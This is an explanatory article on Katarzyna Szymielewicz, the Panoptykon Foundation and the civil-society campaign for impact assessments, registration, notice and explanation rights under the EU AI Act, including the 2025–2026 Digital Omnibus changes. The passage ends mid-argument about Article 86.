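# Katarzyna Szymielewicz and the rights of people affected by AI under the EU AI Act

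## Who is Katarzyna Szymielewicz, and what did she and her allies find missing from the AI Act?

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and digital-rights advocate. She co-founded and leads the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw organisation that campaigns for limits on surveillance by states and companies. From 2021 Panoptykon worked with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of similar organisations, and with other groups to change the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the final law in 2024.

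The draft put duties on the companies that build AI systems and, to a lesser extent, on the organisations that use them, but it gave no rights to affected people. An affected person is anyone an AI system helps to make a decision about, or who otherwise feels its effects, even if they never use the system. Examples include a job applicant whom a program ranks low and a benefit claimant whom it marks as a likely fraudster.

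A group of young lawyers started Panoptykon in 2009. According to a profile from UODO, Poland's data protection authority, they objected to treating new technology as a universal cure for social problems. They began as a watchdog, reading draft laws on the use of citizens' data and intervening where they saw a threat to freedom or privacy. Szymielewicz studied law in Warsaw and development studies in London and has worked for the international law firm Clifford Chance. According to her UODO biography, she was vice-president of EDRi from 2012 to 2020 and joined Poland's Council for Digital Affairs in January 2024.

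Panoptykon Foundation's *Our team* page lists Szymielewicz as president and director of advocacy and strategy. She is also a senior adviser at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, where her subjects include algorithmic accountability, the idea that whoever uses an automated system to make decisions must answer for them. AI is only part of Panoptykon's work. The foundation has won a case about surveillance at the European Court of Human Rights, and in November 2026 it published *Czy Palantir może szpiegować polskie wojsko*, an article about whether the American software company Palantir could spy on the Polish army.

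### "Black-Boxed Politics"

Szymielewicz set out her view of accountability before the AI Act, in the January 2020 essay *Black-Boxed Politics* (Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz, 2020). The essay attacks the common excuse that AI systems are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow, and that requiring explanations makes them less accurate.

The three authors first ask why a given system is opaque. Neural networks are opaque for a technical reason, since they make so many small calculations that no person can retrace them in detail. But much of what companies sell as AI is older and simpler, such as linear and logistic regression, which add up weighted factors, and decision trees, which work through a series of questions. A person can usually read these models. Many of the systems that became notorious for bias were this simple, and calling everything AI lets their designers claim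 they are too complex to explain, which is true only of systems like neural networks.

Secrecy can stop outsiders from inspecting an AI system even when they could understand it. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme funded iBorderCtrl, a project to build an AI lie detector for policing the Union's borders. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for documents about it, including an ethics assessment. The authorities refused, saying the ethics report and the publicity strategy were commercial information belonging to the companies involved. Foryciarz and colleagues note that neither the Commission nor the developers gave any technical reason why outsiders could not inspect the software. They also cite with approval a Council of Europe recommendation that public authorities should not buy AI from suppliers who use trade secrecy to block a human rights assessment or its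 publication.

Organisations also choose which model to use. The British data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, had advised them in draft guidance to prefer models that people can interpret. The essay predicts that some will ignore this advice. A company may believe that opaque models are always more accurate, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued is often false. It may also want to impress investors, avoid the work of preparing data, or keep others from examining its model closely.

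Some systems really are too complex to follow. For these, the paper shifts the focus from how the model calculates to what people decided when they built it. Its main example is a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. A study in *Science* found that the program recommended healthier White patients ahead of Black patients with greater medical need. The program's designers had treated high cost as a sign of high need, and American hospitals spend less on Black patients. Anyone who knew that the program predicted costs could have objected without seeing the code.

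A fictional version of the story shows where such choices arise. A hospital has 50 places in a care programme and more than 1,200 patients. Before the data scientist, Jasmine, can build a model, the doctors have to decide what makes a patient "needy", which could be poor health, old age or having no relatives who can help. They also have to decide whether it is worse to leave out a sick patient or to give a place to a healthy one, because a model that makes fewer mistakes of one kind will usually make more of the other. Hospital records do not measure need directly, so Jasmine must use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the number of chronic conditions. Proxies can mislead. A program meant to predict crime may instead predict arrests, and police arrest people in some communities far more readily than in others.

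An organisation can document and publish what the system is for, how its designers turned that purpose into something measurable, which data they used, which errors they accepted and how they tested the result. Foryciarz and colleagues also ask the owners of opaque systems to disclose the type and structure of the model, to report "stress tests" of how its results change under different conditions, and to explain sample decisions where they can. Data scientists already have templates for such documents, including "model cards" and "datasheets". Foryciarz and colleagues want openness where systems make decisions that affect people, particularly in the public sector, but they call public examination of every design decision in every system neither feasible nor necessary.

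### Do some models resist explanation?

Explaining a single result of a neural network usually means estimating which inputs mattered most, and even that can be hard, as the essay concedes. Much like the essay, Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* says that engineers cannot make sense of the individual numerical links inside a trained network but do know how such systems work. The concession therefore barely weakens the argument so long as the dispute is about purpose and design.

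A later American case supports this point. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or operation. The company called it a support tool. Journalists at STAT, a medical news outlet, found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and patients lost cover for care that their own doctors thought necessary. The 1% target was a management rule, so an internal memo would have revealed it, but research into the model's inner workings would not.

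The argument is weaker when one person wants to know the reason for one decision. Documents about the whole system may show a rejected applicant that its designers chose a poor proxy, but not whether the proxy changed the outcome for that applicant. Szymielewicz took up this problem in a summary for the Panoptykon Foundation (2021) of a discussion among researchers and advocates. The speakers distinguished between explaining a single decision and explaining a system, and accepted that no explanation is ever "full", since complex systems produce effects that nobody expects. They also doubted that most people want technical explanations. Affected people often want to know which data a system uses, who can see the data and how to challenge the result. On this view, a real chance to contest a wrong decision matters more than an account of how the system reached it.

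One speaker, the computer scientist Reuben Binns, proposed a stricter rule. He said that transparency should increase with power, and that powerful organisations should not use unexplainable AI systems on people without power. *Black-Boxed Politics* favours interpretable models but would still let an organisation keep an opaque one if it documented its choices.

The essay's argument also applies better to some AI systems than to others. Its examples are models that somebody built for one task, with a chosen target. An employer can now ask a general-purpose language model to rank applications without anyone having defined a "good applicant" in a formula. The employer still chooses its instructions, its tests and how much weight its staff give to the ranking, and it could disclose those choices. But the disclosure would be less complete than in the hospital's case, because the standard the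 model applies may not be written down anywhere.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects on political grounds that transparency promises to empower individuals but leaves them dependent on experts, who must interpret whatever the authorities release. She wants governments to justify a system as a whole, in language the public can follow and against standards set by politics. Her remedy is close to the essay's conclusion, which calls for democratic oversight of technical choices that have political effects. But the essay does not specify an oversight body or its procedure, and without them a published model card may have no reader with the power to act on it.

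### The unemployed in Poland

Panoptykon had first-hand knowledge of such a system. In 2014 Poland's government told job centres to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which combined them with data already on file, such as age and education, and calculated a score. The profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from finding work, could get very little.

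Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz examined the scheme in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 Panoptykon report. They found that unemployed people did not know how their answers became a score and had no proper way to appeal against the profile. Clerks could change the computer's result but rarely did. The system was a questionnaire with points attached, not a neural network, so the people who ran it could have explained it to anyone. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had to set out the scope of the data in a statute rather than a ministerial regulation. The government abandoned profiling the following year. The ruling concerned the legal basis for collecting data and did not establish a general right to an explanation or an appeal when a public body scores people.

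### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission modelled its AI Act on EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, usually using technical standards. National authorities then monitor the market for dangerous goods. The people a product might harm have no role in this process.

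For AI, this approach gives most of the duties to the provider, the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the company or authority that uses the system in its own work. The 2021 proposal and the campaign's papers call the deployer the "user", so the "user" of an AI system for welfare claims is the welfare office, not the claimant.

The proposal sorted AI systems by risk:

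- It banned a short list of practices as unacceptable, including some forms of manipulation and of social scoring.
- It imposed strict duties on high-risk systems. Some of these were products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law already covered. The others fell under eight headings in an annex, Annex III, which took in education, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and migration.
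- It required openness about certain systems that might mislead people, such as chatbots.
- It left everything else largely alone.

Suppose a company sold a city a program to score benefit claims. As provider, the company would have to manage risks, check the program's training data, write technical documentation, assess whether the program met the legal requirements and register it in a new EU database. The city would have to follow the instructions, monitor the program and keep its logs. The scheme did not mention claimants who lost benefits because of a wrong score.

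Checking products before sale can stop a faulty system before it harms anyone, and it does not rely on a victim to notice the harm, find a lawyer and complain. People in Europe also already had rights under data protection and equality law. Speakers at the discussion that Szymielewicz summarised for the Panoptykon Foundation thought that in many cases the necessary laws existed but the will to enforce them was missing.

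A provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do. A scoring program may be fairly harmless when a city uses it to decide which claimants to telephone first, but ruinous when the city uses it to stop payments. This was the campaigners' main objection to the draft's structure. In their first joint statement on the proposal, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), they called the draft's approach to risk "dysfunctional" because the level of risk depends partly on context and nobody can fully settle it in advance.

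They also found the risk classes rigid. The Commission would be able to add new uses to the high-risk list, but only under the eight existing headings, and the draft had no procedure for extending the list of banned practices. Healthcare and insurance had no heading of their own. The signatories objected that European standards bodies, which they described as opaque, private and dominated by industry, would in effect use technical standards to decide questions such as how much bias a provider must remove. They wanted elected lawmakers to keep those decisions. Enforcement also looked understaffed, as the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for supervision.

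The draft's largest gap was that it gave people affected by AI no individual rights, no way to seek redress, alone or as a group, and no way to take part when an authority investigated a system. The campaigners asked that deployers be required to assess and register their use of high-risk systems, and that affected people receive notice and an explanation and have the right to complain and go to court.

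### The campaign

The joint statement came out on 30 November 2021 with the names of 114 organisations. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115, and the number later rose to 123. Ten organisations drafted it: EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon, epicenter.works, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Bits of Freedom, Fair Trials, PICUM (which works for undocumented migrants) and ANEC (which represents consumers in standard-setting). This mix helps explain why the statement includes demands about disability, migration and policing as well as algorithms.

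In spring 2022 the coalition turned the statement into a series of issue papers. In the paper on deployers' duties, EDRi, Panoptykon and their partners wrote their demands as amendments, including new articles, in the Parliament's own format, so that a member could table them with little further work. In May 2022 the coalition responded to the Parliament's draft report, in which the members in charge of the file had proposed changes to the Commission's text.

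Two public appeals followed in 2023. The first came in April, before the Parliament settled its position. The second came in July, when the Act had reached the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council of member states' governments and the Commission agree on a final text. Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* reproduces the July appeal, which lists accountability and redress for affected people as its first demand. In August Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, ran an analysis that Panoptykon also published. It complained of secrecy and heavy corporate lobbying in the trilogue, but found grounds for optimism, which it credited to civil society.

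Panoptykon therefore helped write the founding statement and at least one of the papers that turned it into legal text. Both documents credit organisations, not individuals, so it is impossible to tell how much of the wording came from Panoptykon. Its team page describes Karolina Iwańska, who worked in this field at the foundation, as a specialist in advocacy on internet platforms and AI who later moved to a similar post at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which also signed the 2021 statement.

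After the Act had passed, Szymielewicz spoke about the result in her own name in an English-language interview with Henning (2024), *No change has happened, absolutely none*. She said that Panoptykon was trying to find out which surveillance systems the Polish administration used, especially at the country's eastern border, but could get almost no information. The foundation could see a fence with cameras but did not know whether the authorities collected biometric data there or profiled the people who tried to cross. She had hoped that the Act's public databases would show which AI systems the state was using, but was "less sure of this happening" because the Council and the Parliament had added exemptions late in the trilogue. In her experience, governments always asked for such exemptions in the name of national security.

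She was not hostile to the AI Act. She told Henning that EU regulation usually sets out to solve real problems, and compared the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, which she thought clever in principle. She said companies had responded to that law with irritating practices that made consumers resent it, and she feared the same could happen again. By then Panoptykon had two lawyers working on EU policy, including Szymielewicz, and two on national affairs. One of their few priorities was monitoring how Poland put the AI Act into practice.

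## What must organisations using AI assess and publish?

The coalition wanted deployers to assess and register each high-risk AI system before using it. The assessment, a written account of how the system might harm people's rights, became known as a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA.

The coalition's main reason was that providers cannot foresee every use, which was also its objection to the draft as a whole. EDRi's *Introduce obligations on users of high-risk AI systems*, one of the coalition's 2022 issue papers, gives the example of a facial authentication system that meets every technical requirement in the draft Act but can still lead to disproportionate surveillance when a particular shopping centre installs it. The coalition also had a political reason. If the law relied on providers to find and fix every problem, large technology companies would in effect set the terms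 on which public services ran. The Dutch government had already developed an impact assessment for public authorities that use algorithms.

### Draft Articles 29a and 29b

EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* turns these duties into two new articles. Under Article 29a, the deployer would first define the groups of people whom the system was likely to affect. Article 29b would then require it to:

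- state the purpose of the system and where and for how long it would run, and check that this use was lawful;
- describe the likely effects on fundamental rights, including indirect ones, as well as any particular risk to marginalised people, the environment or the public interest;
- notify outside bodies, such as equality bodies, consumer agencies and data protection authorities, and give them six weeks to respond;
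- set out how it would reduce each harm and how well the remedy was likely to work, and not use the system if it could find no adequate remedy;
- publish the results in the EU database.

A deployer would have to repeat the exercise for each new deployment. If the system posed a particular risk to one group, the deployer would also have to contact organisations that represent that group.

The coalition left the most important judgement, whether the remedies were adequate, to the deployer. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, could use the assessment in an investigation but would not have to approve it. Outside comment and publication would be the main pressures on deployers to be honest, so a weak register would also weaken the assessments.

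If only providers had registered systems, the EU database would have shown which systems were on sale but not who used them or for what. AlgorithmWatch's *Ensure consistent and meaningful public transparency* (2023), drafted with support from Panoptykon and three other organisations, therefore proposed a separate entry for each use of a high-risk system. The entry would name the deployer and give the purpose, place and period of use, the people likely to be affected and the results of the FRIA. It would also explain the main design choices, including what the system was built to optimise. That explanation would have shown that the American hospital program described in *Black-Boxed Politics* predicted costs.

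Public authorities would have had to register every AI system they used, whatever the risk. The register would have included harmful systems that the high-risk list missed. It would also have included spam filters and translation tools, making it harder to find the few entries that matter.

### What the Parliament and the final Act kept

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted much of the coalition's draft in its own Article 29a. Its negotiators then gave up several parts in the trilogue. The final rules are in Article 27, which covers the assessment, and Articles 49 and 71, which cover registration and the database.

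| | Coalition's draft | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess? | Every deployer of a system on the Annex III list | The same, except for critical infrastructure such as power and water supply | Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that score credit or assess people for life and health insurance; critical infrastructure exempt |
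| When? | Before each new deployment | Before first use, and again if circumstances change | Before first use, with updates if circumstances change |
| What must it cover? | Purpose, legality, effects on rights, the environment and marginalised groups, remedies | Much the same, plus human oversight, complaints and redress | How and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it affects, risks to them, human oversight, and measures if harm occurs |
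| Must the deployer consult? | Yes, with six weeks for replies | Yes, "to best extent possible", with six weeks for replies; smaller companies exempt | No |
| Does a bad result block use? | Yes, if the deployer finds no adequate remedy | Yes, and the deployer must tell the provider and the authority | Not under Article 27 |
| Who sees the result? | Everyone | The authority; the public sees a summary from public authorities and the largest online platforms | The authority; the public sees a summary from most public authorities |
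| Who registers its use? | Every deployer | Public authorities and the largest online platforms | Public authorities |

The coalition claimed credit for the existence of FRIAs but doubted that they would prevent much harm. Its verdict, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (April 2024), is a joint text by several organisations, and Karolina Iwańska, formerly of Panoptykon, contributed to it. The text objects that a deployer must list the risks but has no explicit duty to judge whether they are acceptable or to prevent them. The deployer only has to say what it will do once a risk has materialised, when the harm has probably already happened.

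This is a fair reading of Article 27, but Article 26 partly fills the gap. A deployer that has reason to believe a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. The Act does not link this duty to the FRIA. A deployer could therefore record a serious risk in its assessment and still use the system if it judged that the risk was not serious enough to require suspension.

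Negotiators dropped the requirement to consult affected groups at the last stage of the negotiations. The Act's preamble still encourages deployers to involve representatives of these groups where appropriate, but it isn't binding. So the people who know most about how a benefits system goes wrong may have no say before it is introduced.

### Police, migration and border control

The database is open to the public except for one section, which the negotiators created for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Providers and deployers in these fields register there, and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the entries. These entries also leave out the description of the data a system uses, and police forces and border agencies do not have to add a summary of their FRIA. According to Amnesty International, "exceptional reasons of public security" can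 also exempt these agencies from notifying the market surveillance authority of their FRIA.

Szymielewicz had hoped the database would help her find out which systems Poland used at its eastern border. If the border authorities use high-risk AI, their entries will be in the closed section. If they use a system solely for national security, the Act does not apply to it.

Police forces usually defend secrecy by arguing that suspects could evade a tool they knew about. This is a reason to withhold technical details or the location of a particular operation, but a much weaker reason to hide that a force uses a certain kind of system.

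### A town hall and a supermarket

Suppose a town hall buys a program to screen benefit claims, and a supermarket chain buys one to rank CVs. Annex III lists both uses, so both programs are normally high-risk and their providers must register them.

The town hall must complete a FRIA before it first uses its program. It must explain how officials will use the results, which claimants the program affects, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and how the town hall will handle complaints. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority. It then registers itself in the EU database, selects the provider's entry for the program and adds a summary of the FRIA, which a claimant or a journalist can read.

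The supermarket chain does not have to do any of this. A rejected applicant can look up the CV program in the database and read its provider's description, but the database will not show that the supermarket uses it. Amnesty International and its partners called the lack of registration by private deployers a "critical issue".

These duties depend on the kind of organisation, not on how much harm the system could do. If the town hall used the same CV program to hire clerks, it would have to assess and register that use as well. A bank that scores loan applicants must complete a FRIA and send the results to the authority, but it does not have to register its use, so its customers have no right under these rules to see even a summary.

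There are good reasons to be stricter with public bodies. They hold sensitive data and can take away people's income, and a claimant cannot go to a different town hall. But a job applicant cannot easily avoid a CV-screening program either if most large employers in the area use it.

### Do FRIAs duplicate data protection law?

Opponents of FRIAs argued that European law already required the same work. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment must describe what the organisation plans to do, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. A FRIA requires much of the same information.

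Lawrence-Archer (2023) replied to this objection in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion that the law firm AWO wrote on a client's instructions and that the campaign group Avaaz put online. The opinion identifies several gaps in the GDPR's rules.

An organisation needs a DPIA only when it handles personal data. A police force that used anonymous crime statistics to decide where to patrol would not need one. Yet it could send more officers to neighbourhoods with many ethnic minority residents, and those patrols could affect residents' liberty and lead to discrimination.

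DPIAs also seem to concentrate on privacy and data security. Lawrence-Archer cites official guidance in France, the Netherlands and Ireland that focuses on leaks and unauthorised access. The Irish regulator's examples of risk do not include discrimination by a biased algorithm. But Lawrence-Archer concedes that nobody can show conclusively what DPIAs leave out, because organisations rarely publish them.

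Under the GDPR, the data protection authority has to intervene when an organisation cannot control a risk, whereas the Parliament's text would have required the deployer itself to refrain from using the system. The two documents overlap, but Lawrence-Archer said a deployer could prepare them together.

Opponents also cited the provider's duty to manage risks and the reporting of serious incidents. Lawrence-Archer replied that incident reports come after the harm, and that a provider cannot know the setting in which its system will be used. For example, a program that predicts problem-solving skill could choose the starting level in an online game or sort applicants for government jobs.

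One of the opinion's examples supports the opposing view. A program that only schedules job interviews would have been high-risk under the draft but would probably not need a DPIA. Requiring a FRIA for it would add paperwork while protecting very few people.

The opinion also defends the Parliament's text better than it defends the final Act, which dropped both the duty to consult and the duty not to deploy. The GDPR now goes slightly further than Article 27 on consultation, since it requires organisations to seek the views of affected people "where appropriate". A FRIA still adds something where a system uses no personal data, and deployers must normally send every FRIA to the authority. Most public authorities also publish a summary. Article 27 lets a deployer build on a DPIA it has already written, which answers much of the complaint about double work.

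### What organisations know about the risks

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and governments, has studied how organisations deal with these risks before the new duties begin. FRA (2025) interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and held focus groups and interviews with people whose rights are at stake. The study covers asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Its examples include systems that assess children's reading or help decide who can get a disability pension.

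Many people who worked with high-risk AI did not know how to assess or reduce its risks systematically. Providers were generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many did not consider other rights. Providers of reading assessments, for example, often failed to ask how their product might affect a child's right to education. Many relied on human oversight as a safeguard, although the person overseeing the system may trust it too much or miss its mistakes.

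Interviews in five countries cannot show how common these failings are across the EU, but they support Lawrence-Archer's suspicion that organisations used to data protection law will look mainly for data protection problems. They also suggest that requiring deployers to write a FRIA will achieve little if they do not know what to put in it.

The Act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to draw up a standard questionnaire to help deployers. In November 2025 the Commission was still preparing further guidance on high-risk systems, and a month later FRA called for clear and consistent guidance on FRIAs that covered all fundamental rights.

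FRA also warned that some harmful systems could fall outside these duties. It wanted a broad definition of AI, because simple systems can discriminate too. Under a narrow definition, a scheme as simple as Poland's profiling of the unemployed might not count as AI.

The other way to avoid these duties is a "filter" that the negotiators added to Article 6. A provider can declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it performs only a simple or preparatory task, such as handling files. This would exempt the interview scheduler. The filter does not apply to systems that profile people, so it should not normally exempt a program that ranks applicants. But the provider first decides whether the filter applies, and the agency wants the Commission and national authorities to watch closely how providers use it.

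### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, amended the AI Act before most of the duties on high-risk systems had begun. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change mainly to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities and testing arrangements. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standards only in October 2026, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep updated.

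Under the amended Article 113, the duties for systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. These include the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which deployers would otherwise have had to complete from August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers apply from 2 August 2028.

Under its original proposal, the Commission could have ended the delay early if it decided that the market was ready. Panoptykon objected that authorities, businesses and users of AI would be unable to plan, according to the Polish government's table of responses to the proposal (*Tabela uwag*, gov.pl). AI Chamber, a business group, wanted an unconditional two-year delay for everything in the Act that had not yet taken effect, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The final law has fixed dates, so Panoptykon got the certainty it wanted, but the duties can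 no longer start early.

The Commission also proposed deleting a duty to register systems in the database. Under Article 49(2), a provider that uses the filter to exempt its system must still register it, so that others can notice and question the exemption. According to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*, the Commission estimated that deleting the duty would save a company €100 on average, or about two and a half hours of work. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals urged lawmakers in February 2026 to keep the rule.

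By April the Parliament and the Council had taken positions that would still leave useful facts out of the register. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) complained that providers would not have to list the countries where they sold an exempted system or give their reason for exempting it. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, a copy of the same text, lists Panoptykon among the signatories.

The final law keeps the duty to register exempted systems but reduces the information that providers must enter. Providers must still document their reasons for the exemption, and national authorities can ask to see them. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) welcomed keeping the duty but said that affected people and researchers would have less information with which to check providers' decisions. It urged the Parliament to reject the whole deal because of this and the delays. The European Parliament's *Simplification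 of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Some critics thought the Omnibus did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU had only given itself more time. That is largely true for deployers, because the Omnibus postponed the FRIA but kept the idea behind it.

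The database is also late. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. The Omnibus had postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but not the separate article on registration, so companies may still have had to register by 2 August 2026, before the database existed. A company could argue that it had nothing to register, because the rules defining a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 either. Until the database is set up, a benefit claimant who wants to know whether the town hall uses AI has no EU register to consult.

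## Can a person learn that AI was used and why a decision was made?

The Commission's 2021 proposal required that people be able to tell when they were dealing with a chatbot, but employers that used AI to rank CVs and welfare offices that used it to assess claims did not have to tell the people affected anything. In their 2022 amendments, EDRi, Panoptykon and their partners pointed out that this was anomalous, since chatbots usually posed less risk.

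The duty to inform people came from Article 52 of the draft, which covered chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric traits. Even for these systems, people would learn only that AI was in use, not what it was for or who was using it.

### What the coalition proposed

The coalition's version of Article 52 would have required every deployer of a system on the high-risk list to inform the people exposed to it. The notice would have given the system's purpose, mentioned the right to an explanation and pointed to the system's entry in the EU database. Police could have withheld the notice only where strictly necessary in a specific case.

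Another new paragraph was much broader, covering any system that profiles people or recommends things to them, including targeted advertising, personalised prices and some search engines. That would have meant so many notices that most people would probably have dismissed them unread, as they do with cookie banners.

Anyone significantly affected by a decision could also have asked for an explanation, even if AI had only assisted a human. The deployer would have had to give:

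- the reasoning behind the system's result in that case, in plain language;
- the personal data or other information that had a significant effect on the result;
- the group into which the system had put the person;
- whether people in similar circumstances got the same result and, if not, why;
- whether a human took a meaningful part in the decision, and how far the result influenced them;
- how to seek a remedy.

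Draft Article 55b restated notice and explanation as individual rights. The most ambitious item on its list is the comparison with other people. A rejected applicant who learns that a bank lent to someone with the same income and debts can start to build a discrimination case, which is hard to do from their own file alone. But the bank would have decided which customers counted as similar.

### Why the coalition did not rely on the GDPR

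Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The coalition's main objection was that Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions. Many important decisions involve a person at some stage. In Poland's job centres, clerks could change a profile but rarely did, and that power alone might have been enough to take the scheme outside Article 22. The GDPR also covers only personal data, which left a further gap.

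Lawyers also disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. Article 22 does not list one, and the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble. The coalition cited Sandra Wachter and other scholars who had argued that no such right existed. Public authorities in the EU already had to give reasons for their decisions, and the coalition wanted the AI Act to adapt that duty to AI.

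### Two rulings that widened the GDPR

The EU Court of Justice has since answered part of this criticism. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the score to banks, which then grant or refuse the loan. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* summarises the ruling. Article 22 can therefore apply to the scoring even when a person at the bank signs off on the final decision.

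The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone company turned down a customer because an automated credit check had rated her as unreliable. She asked how the credit agency had reached its assessment, and the agency refused to tell her, partly to protect trade secrets. In February 2025 the Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions. The agency had to describe, clearly and concisely, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

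The coalition's account of the GDPR was therefore fair in 2022 but is now partly out of date. The rulings do not help someone if an official actually weighed their case independently, or if the system that affected them used no personal data.

### The trade-secrets objection

Credit agencies and banks regard their scoring models as valuable proprietary information that competitors could copy. For this reason, Szymielewicz and her colleague Wojciech Klicki accepted that explanations to customers would not reveal the models' logic (Panoptykon Foundation, 2019).

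In the Austrian case, the Court ruled that a company cannot withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. This is a reasonable compromise, though it may mean a long procedure to answer a simple question.

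In most cases, explaining a decision should not expose trade secrets or help people manipulate the system. Telling a customer that an overdue loan lowered her credit score does not reveal the scoring formula to her or to a competitor. If she repays the loan to raise her score, she also becomes a better borrower. The objection to explaining decisions is stronger for fraud detection, because a list of warning signs would help fraudsters avoid them.

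A Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether an expert witness who used AI or similar software to prepare a report must account for every calculation. EU Law Radar says that requiring this would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, but that otherwise the software licence would determine how much anyone can learn.

### What Articles 26(11) and 86 require

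Article 26(11) of the final Act removes the anomaly. A deployer that uses a high-risk system from the Annex III list to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is using the system, even if they don't ask. The supermarket chain that uses AI to rank CVs, for example, will have to tell its applicants.

The Parliament's 2023 text would also have required the notice to state the system's purpose, the type of decision and the person's right to an explanation. The negotiators moved these details to the non-binding preamble. For policing, the Act refers to a separate data protection law that lets member states delay or limit the information people receive. The coalition wanted a wider duty to notify people of targeted advertising and recommendations, but the final Act does not include it.

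Article 86 contains the right to an explanation, which depends on several conditions:

- The system must be high-risk and on the Annex III list. Systems for critical infrastructure do not count, nor do systems that properly qualify for the Article 6 filter.
- The deployer must have made the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. The preamble has a narrower phrase, "based mainly".
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, as the refusal of a job or a loan would.
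- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

If these conditions are met, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act leaves out the Parliament's proposal that deployers also explain the input data, and the coalition's proposal for a comparison with similar people.

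The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, suggests borrowing from Polish administrative law, which requires an official decision to state its legal basis, its outcome and the factual and legal reasons for it. This would give applicants more than a general description of the software.

EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person entitled to an explanation under the GDPR must normally rely on the GDPR.

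### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

Deployers do not yet have to give notice under Article 26(11), because the Digital Omnibus postponed that duty to December 2027. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, which is still the Act's general starting date in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database.

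Whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation in practice is very doubtful. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is one of the postponed rules. An applicant rejected by a bank could reply that Annex III already lists high-risk uses, and that late technical standards do not prevent the bank from explaining its decision. This argument is plausible, but Article 111 is another obstacle.

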